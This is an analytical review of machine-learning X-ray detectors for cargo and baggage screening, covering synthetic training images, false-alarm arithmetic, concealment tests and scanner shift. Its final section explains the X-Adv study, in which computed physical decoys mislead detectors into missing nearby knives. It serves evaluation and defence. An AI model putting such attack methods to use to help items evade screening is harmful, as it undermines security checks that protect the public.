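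No container image or object scan appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the network could have scored well by remembering a particular load or the exact outline of a particular object. The separation may still be incomplete, because the library included several poses and the paper doesn't specify whether one scan of a model could be in the training set and another in the test set.

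The test varied the loads much more than the objects. If the researchers split the object scans in the same proportion as the images, about 175 scans supplied the targets in 12,500 test images, and each appeared about 70 times. If some objects are consistently easy to find and others consistently hard, whatever the load, the evidence about the detection rate is closer to what 175 trials would give than 12,500. A rate of 90% measured in 175 trials has a margin of error of four or five percentage points either way.

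### Six per cent against seventy-two

The software gave each image the score of its highest-scoring window, as the car detector did. An image of a 40-foot container contains about 370 overlapping windows of the size the networks used. If errors in different windows were independent, a false alarm rate of 6% per container would mean that the network wrongly flagged only about one harmless window in 6,000.

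For each method, the researchers set the threshold so that the software flagged 90% of the test images with a target, then counted false alarms on the images without one.

| What the software used | False alarm rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 85% |
| A learned vocabulary of visual patterns | 75% |
| Fixed patterns such as edges, lines and blobs | 72% |
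| Network trained on cargo scans, 19 layers, plain brightness | 47% |
| Network trained on cargo scans, 11 layers, plain and logarithmic brightness | 15% |
| Network trained on cargo scans, 19 layers, logarithmic brightness | 9% |
| Network trained on cargo scans, 19 layers, plain and logarithmic brightness | 6% |

A program that picked 90% of all containers at random would have a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 90%. False alarm rates of 72% to 85% are therefore not much better than chance. The network trained on photographs, which had come close to the best result on the car test, did worst here. Jaccard and colleagues conclude that features learned from photographs work reasonably well for large objects in X-ray images but don't transfer to this task.

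Using the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness itself cut the 19-layer network's false alarm rate from 47% to 9%. Some benefit makes sense, for the same reason as in the car test. In *A deep learning framework for the automated inspection*, Rogers, Jaccard and Griffin (2017) nevertheless call the result unexpected for a neural network, presumably because a network could in principle learn the conversion itself.

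In an earlier conference paper, the group had reported a much lower false alarm rate of 0.8% at the same detection rate. That test used small square patches instead of whole containers and left out the most difficult backgrounds. About 30 such patches cover a 40-foot container. If each patch had an independent 0.8% chance of a false alarm, roughly one harmless container in five would trigger at least one. A system with an excellent false alarm rate per patch can therefore still be unusable at a port, and buyers who compare published figures need to check what counted as an image in each test.

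Jaccard and colleagues describe the system's performance as potentially superhuman. It may have been, since people find these objects very hard to see, but the researchers didn't test any officers on the same images.

### Nine finds and six thousand false alarms

Half of the test images contained a target, a far higher share than in real traffic. If 10 of 100,000 containers held one, software with a 90% detection rate and a 6% false alarm rate would find 9 of them but also flag about 6,000 harmless containers. About one in 670 flagged containers would hold a target.

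The same calculation works for any traffic and any software:

right flags / wrong flags = (targets / harmless containers) × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

In this example, the odds that a flag is correct are (10 / 99,990) × (0.90 / 0.06), or about 1 in 667. The second factor comes from the software, whose flag multiplies the odds of a target by 15. For the best of the older methods, that factor was 1.25. The first factor depends on the smugglers, so improving the software doesn't change it. If targets were ten times rarer, there would be about one find and still 6,000 false alarms.

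Looking again at 6,000 images to find nine objects is more realistic than opening 6,000 containers, which nobody could do. *Smarter Screening*, a case study published by the World Trade Organization, reports that Lithuanian Customs has to review around 1,000 images of lorries and railway wagons a day when all its border posts are operating. A train can have about 60 wagons, and analysts get up to 30 minutes to review it, or 30 seconds per wagon. The 2016 software took 3.5 seconds per image, so it would finish such a train in three and a half minutes. At a 6% false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag three or four of the wagons, and about 60 images a day across the country.

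If one vehicle in 10,000 held a target, analysts would see a correct flag about once every eleven days, after more than 600 wrong ones, and would have good reason to start dismissing flags. Airports insert fictional items on the screen partly to deal with this problem, so that screeners see targets more often. Rogers and colleagues report that researchers were exploring the same training for cargo officers.

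The 2017 follow-up by Rogers, Jaccard and Griffin greatly improved the ratio. They used scans at two beam energies, hoping the network would learn about materials and use this to suppress false alarms. They also trained it on pairs of images that were identical except for the inserted object. The new system detected 95% of containers with a target at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. In the example of 100,000 containers, that makes nine or ten finds and about 400 false alarms, so one flag in 43 is correct. The abstract mentions no test with objects physically hidden in cargo.

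Customs services that use such software seldom publish the numbers needed for this calculation. Utpat and colleagues report that the precision of India's system, which they call its hit rate, has risen, but they do not give the earlier or later figure.

### A random load and a chosen one

Projection is a good way to test whether software can detect an object that overlaps with cargo in the image. The tester knows exactly where the object is, can place the same object in thousands of loads, and can change one thing at a time. A staged test could not cover 12,500 combinations of object and cargo.

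But the experiment paired objects with loads at random, and a smuggler doesn't. Suppose a detector finds 99% of targets in nine-tenths of all loads and 9% in the remaining tenth. With random pairing, its detection rate is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%

A smuggler who always used the difficult tenth of loads would face a detection rate of 9%. These figures are invented, and a smuggler would have to know which loads were difficult and have a believable reason to ship them. Still, a published rate of 90% could describe either this detector or one that finds 90% of targets in every kind of load, and an agency would want to know which it was buying. With projected images, the tester can sort the results by type of load and report the worst group as well as the average. Jaccard and colleagues reported only overall rates.

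The researchers also used only objects they already had. Staged scans have the same limit. Vanessa Pirotta, who led a study of wildlife smuggling, says in Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) that researchers can mock up only what officers have detected before.

Jaccard and colleagues wrote that the system needed more research before anyone used it in the field, and that tests on real images with realistic placement were essential.

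### A check against real scans

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, later had real examples to work with, which the UCL group lacked. They had 387 scans of lorries from a controlled experiment, with real target objects among the goods. In *Synthetic threat injection using digital twin informed augmentation* (2022), Krofcheck, John and colleagues used these scans to test whether projected objects improve a detector that already has real examples. They trained six detectors on the real scans alone, then trained the same six again with enough projected objects to nearly double the number of training examples. They tested both sets of detectors on real scans.

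The added images didn't help. Average mAP fell by 3 points for a target with a simple shape and by 7 for a more complex one, though neither drop was statistically significant. All six detectors got worse at finding the simple target, but their results weren't independent, because they shared the same training and test images and an oddity in those images could have affected them all.

Krofcheck and colleagues suspect that the extra images made the detectors more general and slightly less tuned to the placements in this experiment. They didn't test this explanation, which is a generous one for a disappointing result. The test set was only a tenth of the 387 scans, and they note that earlier studies had 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Their result doesn't contradict the UCL experiment, where projected images were the only ones available. It does show that inserting more objects into a small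 collection of scans doesn't always make a better detector.

They also thought imprecise geometry might be part of the problem, so they built a simulated scanner in a game engine to calculate how an object's shadow changes with its position. Later projections could then match the object's intended position.

### What has become available since

Public cargo data remain scarce. *Advancing Intelligent Logistics* (2025), a Malaysian study, found only two accessible collections of cargo X-ray images. The study used a private set of about 1,600 images from a security company that also employed some of the researchers. Its best detector had an mAP of 98.44, but most of the 11 categories were kinds of cargo, such as drums, food and refrigerators. Finding a refrigerator helps to check a cargo declaration, but it is little evidence that the detector could find small hidden objects. The final test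 used 160 images, or about 15 per category if they were evenly spread.

Work on synthetic images has advanced faster, mostly for bags and parcels. *OneFocus* still uses the attenuation law and explains why a common way of blending photographs fails for X-rays. If one object passes 50% of the beam and another passes 80%, adding their images gives 130%, which is more than the source emitted, while multiplying them gives the correct 40%. Other researchers use a generative model to produce the whole image. The system in *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) improved several detectors on public baggage datasets. Such a model can produce arrangements that no library contains, but it has only learned what X-ray images look like, whereas projection builds in at least the basic physics.

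In *Zero-Shot X-ray Security Image Synthesis Via Cross-modal Diffusion*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate a backscatter image of cargo from a transmission scan. They designed their method to work without paired examples because few exist and earlier methods often handled unfamiliar cargo badly. The generated images might be useful for training, but an officer shouldn't treat one as independent evidence about a container, because the scanner took no new measurements to make it.

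A study can also lack real scans of harmless cargo. The 2026 muon study had real scans only of loads containing contraband, so its researchers calculated their performance figures from synthetic data.

### What to publish

In a footnote, Jaccard and colleagues explain that they chose the vague term "small metallic threats" to keep malicious actors from finding their results by keyword search. They say only that the objects are similar in shape to hand drills. They covered the objects in the published images with red rectangles and used a pair of bolt cutters to illustrate the effect of the logarithm.

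Cui and Oztan (2019) named their target in their paper's title, *Automated firearms detection in cargo x-ray images using RetinaNet*. They also trained and tested on projected images. Krofcheck and colleagues called their objects Target A and Target B, and used made-up distances and angles in their simulation so that it wouldn't describe any particular scanner.

The disguise probably does little harm to smugglers or to science. It keeps the paper out of a casual search, but anyone who opens it can read the method and the results. Smugglers would gain little from the object's name, because they already know what is in the container. The red rectangles do more harm, because outside readers can't judge whether the examples were hard.

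Secrecy about methods does more harm. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes piecing together the details of ordinary two-dimensional projection from "various obfuscated sources", decades after airports began using it. Every group that reinvents the technique can introduce mistakes, and a detector trained on badly made images may fail without anyone knowing why. Publishing the method carries little risk, since knowing how to insert an object into an image file doesn't help anyone hide one in a container.

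A breakdown of misses by type of load is what an agency most needs to see before it lets software clear containers, but it is also what a smuggler would most like to have. Rogers and colleagues limit their call for open image data to harmless cargo, since they don't expect anyone to release scans of weapons. *Improving customs' border control by creating a reference database* describes a shared collection of illicit and harmless cargo images from different makes of scanner, built to train officers and software, which could hold the sensitive images. Researchers could handle test results in the same way, by publishing the method and the overall rates and giving the list of difficult loads only to the agencies that have to deal with them.

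## Baggage tests with deliberately hidden items and unfamiliar scanners

The UCL group placed its objects in loads at random, so its tests couldn't show how well software performs when a person chooses the hiding place. Most of the public evidence on that question comes from baggage. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 main public collections of X-ray images for inspecting packages. The paper counts containers as packages, but none of the 15 consists of container scans.

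Bag images are much easier to get than cargo images. SIXray, the largest collection on the list, has 1,059,231 images from subway stations. Researchers can also pack a suitcase, scan it and repack it within minutes, and more than half of the images in the CLCXray collection show bags that researchers packed for the purpose. Doing the same with a container takes a lorry, a forklift and a scanner that a customs service can spare. Baggage images are still scarce compared with ordinary photographs, which Cani and colleagues attribute to sensitivity and copyright, but there are enough for different groups to test their detectors on the same images.

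A bag scan is a transmission image too, so objects overlap in it just as they do in a container scan. Most baggage scanners use two beam energies, and their software colours the picture by type of material.

### What deliberate hiding costs a detector

PIDray, a 2021 dataset, can be used to study the effect of concealment. It has 47,677 X-ray images from security checkpoints at airports, subway stations and railway stations, showing twelve kinds of prohibited item. About 60% of the images are for training, and the rest form three test sets. Images in the easy set contain one prohibited item, and those in the hard set contain several. The hidden set has about 5,000 images in which somebody deliberately concealed the item.

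Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on PIDray and five other collections. Earlier studies had often divided the images differently or calculated mAP in different ways, so nobody could safely compare their scores. Each detector had a backbone, which extracts visual patterns, and a head, which draws the boxes. Some were convolutional networks, which build up an interpretation from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Others were transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other, or hybrids of the two. Three added a module that other researchers had designed for X-ray images to YOLOv8, a widely used convolutional detector. The team started with backbones trained on ordinary photographs, then trained the detectors on each X-ray collection.

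The mAP scores of six of the ten detectors on PIDray's easy and hidden sets were as follows.

| Detector | Easy | Hidden | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 with HGNetV2, a newer convolutional backbone | 91.8 | 80.4 | 11.4 |
| YOLOv8 with Next-ViT-S, a hybrid backbone | 91.2 | 80.3 | 10.9 |
| YOLOv8, standard version | 91.1 | 79.7 | 11.4 |
| Co-DETR, a transformer | 90.4 | 74.1 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv8 with DOAM, a module for overlapping items | 87.0 | 70.2 | 16.8 |
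| DINO, a transformer | 88.4 | 68.4 | 20.0 |

All ten detectors scored between 11 and 20 mAP points lower on the hidden items than on the easy set. The standard YOLOv8 was about 9 points short of a perfect score on the easy set and about 20 short on the hidden one, though it didn't necessarily miss twice as many items, because wrong boxes also lower mAP. A different mix of items probably doesn't explain much of the drop, because mAP gives each kind of item equal weight however often it appears.

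Surprisingly, nine of the ten detectors scored about the same on the hard set as on the easy set, within about a point, so having several prohibited items in one bag made little difference.

Overlap alone doesn't seem to account for the drop either. In OPIXray, another of the collections, airport security inspectors arranged items so that other objects covered them to different degrees. The ten detectors scored only 1 to 5 points lower on the most covered items than on the least covered. The comparison is rough, because OPIXray contains five kinds of cutting tool and PIDray a wider range of items, but it suggests that deliberate hiding makes items harder to detect in ways that a measure of overlap doesn't capture.

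DOAM is meant for items that other objects partly cover, yet adding it to YOLOv8 lowered the score on hidden items by 9.5 points. The other two X-ray modules also made YOLOv8 worse on every collection. Cani and colleagues think the modules, which their designers had tested with older detectors, don't fit well with YOLOv8. This is a useful warning to buyers, since a module that improves one detector can evidently make its successor worse.

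The hidden set tests ordinary concealment. Whoever hid the items can't have been targeting YOLOv8, which came out two years after the images. A smuggler who knew which hiding places a particular detector handles badly would presumably evade it more often than the results on these images suggest.

PIDray's test images also all contain at least one prohibited item, going by the description of the three sets. The test can therefore penalize a detector for drawing a wrong box in such a bag, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would stop a bag with no prohibited items. SIXray could be used to measure this, since fewer than 1% of its million images contain a prohibited item. But the evaluation used a version with boxes drawn around the items, which has only 11,401 images and so leaves out almost all of the bags without prohibited items.

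A smaller problem is that the overall PIDray scores in the main comparison appear to be calculated in two different ways. For five detectors, the overall score equals the plain average of the three test sets, apart from rounding. For the other five, including the standard YOLOv8, it is two to three points higher than that average, presumably because the researchers pooled the images. This inflates the second group's scores relative to the first, so the separate scores for easy and hidden items are safer to compare.

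### A model meets another scanner

Images from one scanner are a distribution shift for a detector trained on another. Baggage scanners may differ in beam energy, viewing angle and colour scheme, and an old machine may produce a different image from a new one of the same model.

The EDS collection was built to measure how well detectors work on unfamiliar scanners. It contains 14,219 images of bags packed with ten kinds of everyday object and scanned on three machines. In the standard test, a detector is trained on one machine's images and scored on another's, which makes six pairings. The mAP scores of two detectors show how much performance depends on the pairing.

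| Trained on | Tested on | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| Scanner 1 | Scanner 3 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| Scanner 2 | Scanner 1 | 45.4 | 57.2 |
| Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| Scanner 3 | Scanner 1 | 58.7 | 69.2 |
| Scanner 3 | Scanner 2 | 59.0 | 70.1 |

The ten detectors' average scores over the six pairings ranged from 41.6 to 65.3. These scores are poor, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from changing the scanner, because the evaluation includes no test on the same scanner used for training. If YOLOv8 scored 85 on such a test, changing the scanner would have lowered its score by about 30 points, whereas a score of 60 would put the drop at about 5 and suggest that the objects were difficult to detect even without the change.

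Both detectors did worst when they were trained on scanner 1 and tested on scanner 2, or the reverse. Object size may be part of the reason. Cani and colleagues count an object as large if it covers more than 96 by 96 pixels, and by their figures 73% of the objects in scanner 1's images are large, compared with 54% for scanner 3 and 29% for scanner 2. A detector trained on scanner 1 is therefore trained mostly on large objects, then tested mostly on smaller ones when it is moved to scanner 2. The contents of the bags may have differed too. But if scale is a big part of the problem, an agency could remove some of it with little effort by resizing the images before running the detector.

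Co-DETR scored higher than YOLOv8 in all six pairings, by about 10 points on average, although YOLOv8 had scored almost 6 points higher on PIDray's hidden items. Cani and colleagues suggest that transformers learn more general descriptions of objects because they process the whole image, but DINO is also a transformer and its average was barely better than YOLOv8's. An agency that chose its detector by the hidden-item score would have picked the wrong one for a port with mixed scanners. Co-DETR's main drawback is that it is slower, taking 187 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card when YOLOv8 took under 8. A customs analyst with half a minute for each railway wagon wouldn't notice the difference.

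All of PIDray's images come from a single scanner, according to *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025). A good PIDray score is therefore no evidence that a detector will work on another machine. EDS includes images from different scanners but was not designed around hidden items. A customs service that installs a new scanner has to deal with hidden items and an unfamiliar machine at the same time, but these tests measure the two problems only separately.

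### CRaFT-XDet and the meaning of "robust"

One response is to design a detector that ignores features specific to a particular scanner or bag. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) present a version of YOLOv8 that they describe as causal and robust. They argue that ordinary training lets a detector rely on accidental clues. If most knives in the training images lie in cluttered bags, for example, the detector may learn to treat clutter as a sign of a knife, and will then do badly wherever that link doesn't hold.

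Their remedy starts by dividing the training images into groups, which they call scanner environments, and asking for a model that works equally well in all of them. Loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how wrong the model's answers are. In simplified form, the new part of the training objective is

average loss over the groups + λ · average over the groups of (slope)² + weighted loss over backgrounds

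where λ sets how much the second term matters. The slope is the rate at which a group's loss would change if somebody scaled the model's output slightly up or down. When the slope is zero in every group, no group would gain from its own adjustment. That is a sign, though not a guarantee, that the model relies on clues that hold everywhere.

The third term sums the average loss for each type of background, weighted by how common that type is. This equals the ordinary average loss over all images, although Hossain and colleagues present it as a correction for background. For example, if 60 images have one type of background and an average loss of 0.2, and 40 have another type and an average loss of 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, which is also the average over all 100 images. Any benefit of the method must therefore come from its other parts.

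SIXray doesn't record which scanner made each image, so Hossain and colleagues used a program to sort the images into five groups by background similarity. They acknowledge that these groups only approximate real scanners. Their mathematical proof also assumes that the groups differ only in background, but a different scanner can also change how the item itself looks.

The paper lists adversarial perturbations among the weaknesses of existing detectors and cites X-Adv as evidence that physical attacks work. Its training objective has a separate term for robustness to perturbations, but the perturbations it describes are blur, random noise and randomly masked patches, and it reports no test against an attack. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they are a poor substitute for the ones an attacker computes. Random masking also differs from concealment by a smuggler, who chooses what to cover.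 The paper's evidence of robustness therefore covers only distribution shift.

The results on that narrower question look good at first. After training on SIXray, the detector reached an mAP of 93.9 on SIXray images it hadn't trained on. With no further training, it scored 88.5 on OPIXray and 81.7 on HiXray, a collection of images from an international airport.

Under a stricter form of mAP, the drop was much steeper, from 80.2 on SIXray to 42.0 on OPIXray and 49.5 on HiXray. The strict score averages results over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes that are in roughly the right place but fit badly lower it. Hossain and colleagues attribute the drop to geometric distortion between scanners. This is probably too harsh on their own detector, because in the evaluation by Cani and colleagues, detectors trained and tested on OPIXray got strict scores of only 34 to 43, and those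 trained and tested on HiXray got 48 to 56. Low strict scores seem to be normal for those two collections, whichever images the detector was trained on.

The HiXray result has a more serious problem, which is that HiXray and SIXray share no object categories. Cani and colleagues list SIXray's categories as guns, knives, wrenches, pliers, scissors and hammers, and HiXray's as portable chargers, water, laptops, phones, tablets, cosmetics and non-metallic lighters. A detector trained only on SIXray has no category for a laptop, and Hossain and colleagues don't explain how they matched the categories to get a score of 81.7. They also report SIXray results for handcuffs and lighters, which are on PIDray's list but not SIXray's. The code they have promised to release may clear this up. Until then, the score isn't usable evidence that the detector works on a new scanner.

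Even if the reported figures are taken at face value, the detector found 84.0% of the items on OPIXray and 79.8% on HiXray. Hossain and colleagues describe this as preserving a "safety-critical guarantee", but that description is hard to justify when the detector missed about one item in five on HiXray.

### Staged smuggling in three dimensions

A team led by Vanessa Pirotta, a marine biologist at Macquarie University in Australia, trained software to find dried seahorses, shark fins and sea cucumbers in luggage. Their study, *Marine wildlife trafficking*, appeared in the journal Frontiers in Ocean Sustainability in June 2026. According to Mongabay's *Thinking how traffickers think* (2026), the team spent six months hiding 68 specimens in and among ordinary belongings, imitating known smuggling methods. Most of the specimens were on loan from the Australian Museum and had come from real seizures.

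They used computed tomography (CT), in which a scanner measures a bag from many angles and a computer calculates a three-dimensional picture. CT estimates how strongly each point inside the bag absorbs X-rays, so objects that overlap in a flat image can appear separately. That makes the task easier than PIDray's, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

Scientific American's *Can AI detect smuggled sea cucumbers?* (2026) reports that the software detected 92% of the specimens overall, with a false alarm rate of about 13%. It detected 96% of seahorses, 95% of shark fins and 86% of sea cucumbers. Pirotta told Mongabay that sea cucumbers vary more in appearance from one specimen to the next than shark fins or seahorses do. The average of the three rates is 92%, so the overall figure probably weights the groups equally rather than by how often travellers carry them.

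False alarms were much more common for seahorses, at 9%, than for the other two groups, at 1% to 2% each. These rates add up to close to the overall 13%, so an airport that cared mainly about shark fins could remove most false alarms by switching off the seahorse alarm. With all three switched on, an alarm multiplies the odds that a bag contains one of these animals by about 7 (92 divided by 13), compared with 15 for the UCL group's 2016 software on metal objects. If one bag in 1,000 contained marine wildlife, about one alarm in 140 would be correct.

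Accounts of the test's size differ. Xinhua reports nearly 300 scans, while Mongabay reports just under 6,000 bags, about 3,500 with specimens and 2,400 without. Both figures can be correct if most of the bags were composites made by threat image projection. A caption in Scientific American supports this, describing two of the example scans as inserted into images of bags. Most of the 6,000 would then be new combinations of far fewer real scans, and those with specimens would all use specimens from the same set of 68. If the team had about the same number of each animal, the 86% for sea cucumbers is based on about two dozen specimens of the animal that varies most.

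Rapiscan, which made the scanners, paid for the research. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent test would be stronger evidence. *Seahorses and shark fins are illegally trafficked* (Pirotta, 2026) presents the software as a tool for airports and mail facilities that would complement searches and biosecurity dogs rather than replace them. The study didn't cover sea freight, where "we know we're missing a lot," Michelle Anagnostou, a wildlife trade researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, told Mongabay.

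### Concealment that nobody has found

Pirotta's warning that researchers can mock up only what officers have detected before applies well beyond wildlife. It describes a selection bias. The methods that smugglers use most aren't necessarily the ones that turn up most in seizure records, because a method gets into the records only when it fails. If a share u of smugglers use a method and officers discover a share c of those attempts, then

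the method's share of all seizures = u · c / (the sum of u · c over all methods)

A method that works perfectly has a c of zero and never appears, however popular it is.

Suppose smugglers use two methods equally often, and officers discover 20% of the attempts with the first method but only 2% with the second. The first will then account for about 91% of seizures. A researcher who wants a realistic test will stage the two methods in the proportions that the records show. Now suppose the software finds 95% of items hidden by the first method and 50% of those hidden by the second. The test will give a detection rate of about 91%, since 0.91 × 95 + 0.09 × 50 ≈ 91. In real traffic, where the methods are equally common, the software would find only 72.5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

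The gap would probably grow once the software was in use. Smugglers who kept losing goods with the first method would have a reason to switch to the second, and as they switched, the real detection rate would fall towards 50%. The test result would still be 91%, because the test is based on what smugglers did before the software was installed.

Images from real checkpoints have the same bias, because someone has to notice an item before it can be labeled. For example, the SIXray dataset originally had 8,929 images labeled as containing prohibited items, and the other million or so were treated as harmless. Other researchers later searched the supposedly harmless images with better software, checked the results by eye, and found 2,578 more that contained prohibited items. More than a fifth of the known positive images had therefore been mislabeled, and any detector trained on the original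 labels had learned to treat those items as harmless. The true number may be higher, since the second search could find only items that both the software and a human checker detected.

Field trials can have the same weakness. *Detect and Trace*, an account of an Australian trial, reports tests of two machine-learning tools during real wildlife seizures and notes that real-world testing of such technology remains limited. Such a trial is more realistic than a staged one because real traffickers packed the goods. But every seizure is a case where concealment failed, so the trial can't show how the tools would perform on the shipments that got through.

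Researchers can reduce the bias without knowing what they are missing. They could train a detector on some hiding methods, then test it on both those methods and others left out of training. The difference between the two scores would be a rough guide to how the detector might do against a method nobody has thought of. They could also ask people who know nothing about the training images to pack the test bags. Keeping old scans also helps, because when officers discover a new method, their agency can search the scans for earlier cases. Pirotta told Scientific American that X-ray images can also help researchers understand how traffickers change their methods over time.

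The cleanest way to check the detection rate is to search a random sample of bags by hand, whatever the image shows, because a thorough search doesn't depend on the item being visible in the scan. But this takes a very large number of searches when smuggling is rare. If one bag in 1,000 contains something, officers would have to search about 100,000 bags to find 100 items, and a detection rate of 90% measured from those 100 would still have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

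## The X-Adv experiment: decoy objects that mislead baggage detectors

In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked the detection software itself, whereas nobody hid the items in the PIDray or wildlife tests with a particular detector in mind. The researchers used a computer to shape solid objects so that a detector would misread a prohibited item lying nearby. They then had the objects made, packed them among ordinary belongings and put everything through a real scanner.

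Liu and colleagues, a team led from Beihang University in Beijing, presented the work in August 2023 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference. To their knowledge, it was the first study of physical adversarial attacks in X-ray imaging. They mention a 2014 attack on a full-body scanner, but it didn't target a neural network.

In a closer precursor from Durham University, *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) scanned bags containing harmless look-alikes of prohibited items, which they called adversarial. However, the objects were not designed by computation, and the researchers tested whether they would cause false alarms, not whether they would help a real item get through. One detector raised false alarms on 5.5% of the look-alikes but recognised only 43% of the real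 items. Another raised false alarms on about 21% of the look-alikes and recognised 85.5% of the real items. *X-Adv* therefore seems to have been the first published attempt to make an X-ray detector fail with physical objects computed for that purpose.

### What the researchers did

The researchers developed the attack on a stand-in model to which they had full access, a version of DOAM, the detector design for partly covered items. A program computed object shapes that made the model err about a nearby prohibited item. The researchers wanted an officer looking at the image to still be able to see the item, because burying it under the decoys would have been ordinary concealment.

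The researchers borrowed laptops, headphones, bags and other belongings from staff and students, packed them together with the prohibited items and the decoys, and had workers run everything through a commercial scanner of a kind used at airports and railway stations. The scans produced 80 test images showing four kinds of cutting tool.

The team then ran three detectors on the images: a separately trained DOAM; LIM, which was also designed for X-ray images; and Faster R-CNN, a widely used general detector. The program that shaped the decoys had no access to any of them, so the experiment measured transfer.

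The researchers tested the decoys in positions that a program had chosen, slightly shifted and rotated from those positions, and scattered at random through the bag. They also inserted the decoys digitally for comparison. The table gives the mAP scores.

| Detector | No decoys | Chosen positions | Small shifts | Random positions | Digital version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 | 30.28 |
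| LIM | 96.20 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 | 29.56 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 | 27.18 |

With the decoys in their chosen positions, all three detectors lost well over half their score. The effect was much weaker when the positions were random. For DOAM, the share of the drop that survived was

(91.35 − 76.17) / (91.35 − 33.16) = 15.18 / 58.19 ≈ 26%

and for the other two it was 28%. After small shifts, between 54% and 69% of the drop remained.

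The most relevant column depends on how much a bag's contents move before they reach the scanner. A traveller can pack carefully but can't control how others later lift, tip or stack the bag, so the result for chosen positions probably overstates the attacker's success. The result for random positions applies to an attacker who doesn't try to keep the decoys in place.

Surprisingly, Faster R-CNN lost the most accuracy, although the stand-in was a DOAM detector. An attacker evidently doesn't need to know the target's exact design. But the three detectors used the same kind of backbone, started from weights trained on the same photographs, and learned from the same 4,537 X-ray images, which the team had made itself. A company's detector, with its own design and training images, could differ from the stand-in much more.

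Digital tests on the OPIXray collection give a rough idea of how much the attack weakens when the decoys are computed against a different detector from the one under attack. Without decoys, four detectors had an average mAP of 71. Decoys computed against the detector under attack cut this to 22, and decoys computed against one of the others cut it to 39. About two-thirds of the drop therefore transferred, again between detectors with the same kind of backbone.

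### Separating the shape from the clutter

Any extra object in a bag clutters the image, so objects of any shape might have caused some of the drop. The researchers checked this by digitally inserting simple objects without using a program to choose their shape or position.

On OPIXray, the simple objects lowered DOAM's mAP from 74.0 to 67.8, while the computed decoys lowered it to 23.1. Across all four detectors, the simple objects lowered mAP by 6 to 12 points and the decoys by 42 to 53. Liu and colleagues conclude that the simple objects "could not successfully attack the detector". That is fair as a comparison, but the simple objects still caused a drop 12% to 29% as large as the decoys did, depending on the detector.

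The physical test had no such control, which matters most for the random positions, where DOAM lost about 15 points. If simple objects had lowered its score by 6 points, as they did digitally, only about 9 of the 15 would be due to the computed shapes, though the real figure could be higher or lower. Scanning the same bags with unshaped objects would have answered the question, and it is odd that the researchers didn't do this when their digital tests included the control.

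The effect also varied so much by item that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. In digital tests on HiXray, the decoys cut DOAM's overall mAP from 63.4 to 39.0 but lowered its score for laptops only from 97.1 to 95.5. The researchers think this is because a laptop fills so much of the image that the detector still has plenty of information to identify it. In the physical test, DOAM's score for scissors fell from 84 to 66, while its score for one of the other cutting tools fell from 83 to 3.

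Another test used decoys computed for one group of prohibited items to hide items of a different kind. The attack still worked, but DOAM's physical mAP was 45.5 instead of 33.2. Liu and colleagues call the attack "slightly" weaker, which understates a difference of 12 points.

### From the image file to the scanner

*PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks on object detectors, reports that these attacks often perform worse in practice than digital results suggest. It attributes this partly to simulations that try only a few simple changes in physical conditions, when real conditions vary continuously and in complicated ways.

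Liu and colleagues write that their physical attack was also weaker than the digital one, and they suspect the same cause. Their figures don't really support that difference. Compared with the digital decoys, the physical ones reduced mAP by 3 points less for DOAM, about the same amount for LIM, and 2.5 points more for Faster R-CNN. Averaged over the three detectors, mAP under attack was 29.1 with physical decoys and 29.0 with digital ones. With only 80 test images, differences of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

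This is probably because the attack relied on shape instead of printed detail. If a solid object is positioned as planned, its shadow in the X-ray image should be close to the computed one.

The attack weakened mainly when the decoys moved, because turning an object changes its shadow and shifting it changes what it overlaps. DOAM's mAP was 30 in the digital version, 33 with the real decoys in place, 51 after small shifts and 76 with random positions. In terms of the formula x + R(M(δ), c), manufacturing (M) and scanning (R) weakened the attack only slightly, while the conditions at the time (c) weakened it a great deal. A digital result for this kind of attack is therefore best read as the score for a bag that is packed perfectly and not disturbed afterwards.

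*PADetBench* also criticises physical tests for failing to hold conditions constant, so a change in the score may have more than one cause. A larger set of scans that Liu and colleagues made for other researchers largely avoids this problem. They packed 210 boxes, scanned each without decoys, then added decoys and scanned the same layout again. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7 to 27.5 in the most difficult version. These scans are better evidence that the decoys caused the drop than the 80 images are, though they come from the same team, scanner model and detector design.

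### Why a lower mAP doesn't mean more smuggling

False boxes also lower mAP, so a fall from 91 to 33 doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of the prohibited items would get through.

If a detector marks the knife in each of ten bags and nothing else, it scores 100. If an attack then makes it draw one false box in each bag, with higher confidence than any correct box, the ten false boxes come first in the ranking by confidence. The precision is then 1/11 at the first correct box, 2/12 at the second, and so on up to 10/20 at the last. These values average 0.33, so the score falls to 33, the same as DOAM's after the attack. But the detector has still marked every knife, and an officer would have reason to open all ten bags.

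Now suppose the attack makes the detector miss seven of the ten knives and draw no false boxes. It scores 30, and seven bags get through. (With the smoothing that some benchmarks use, the first score would be 50 and the second would still be 30.)

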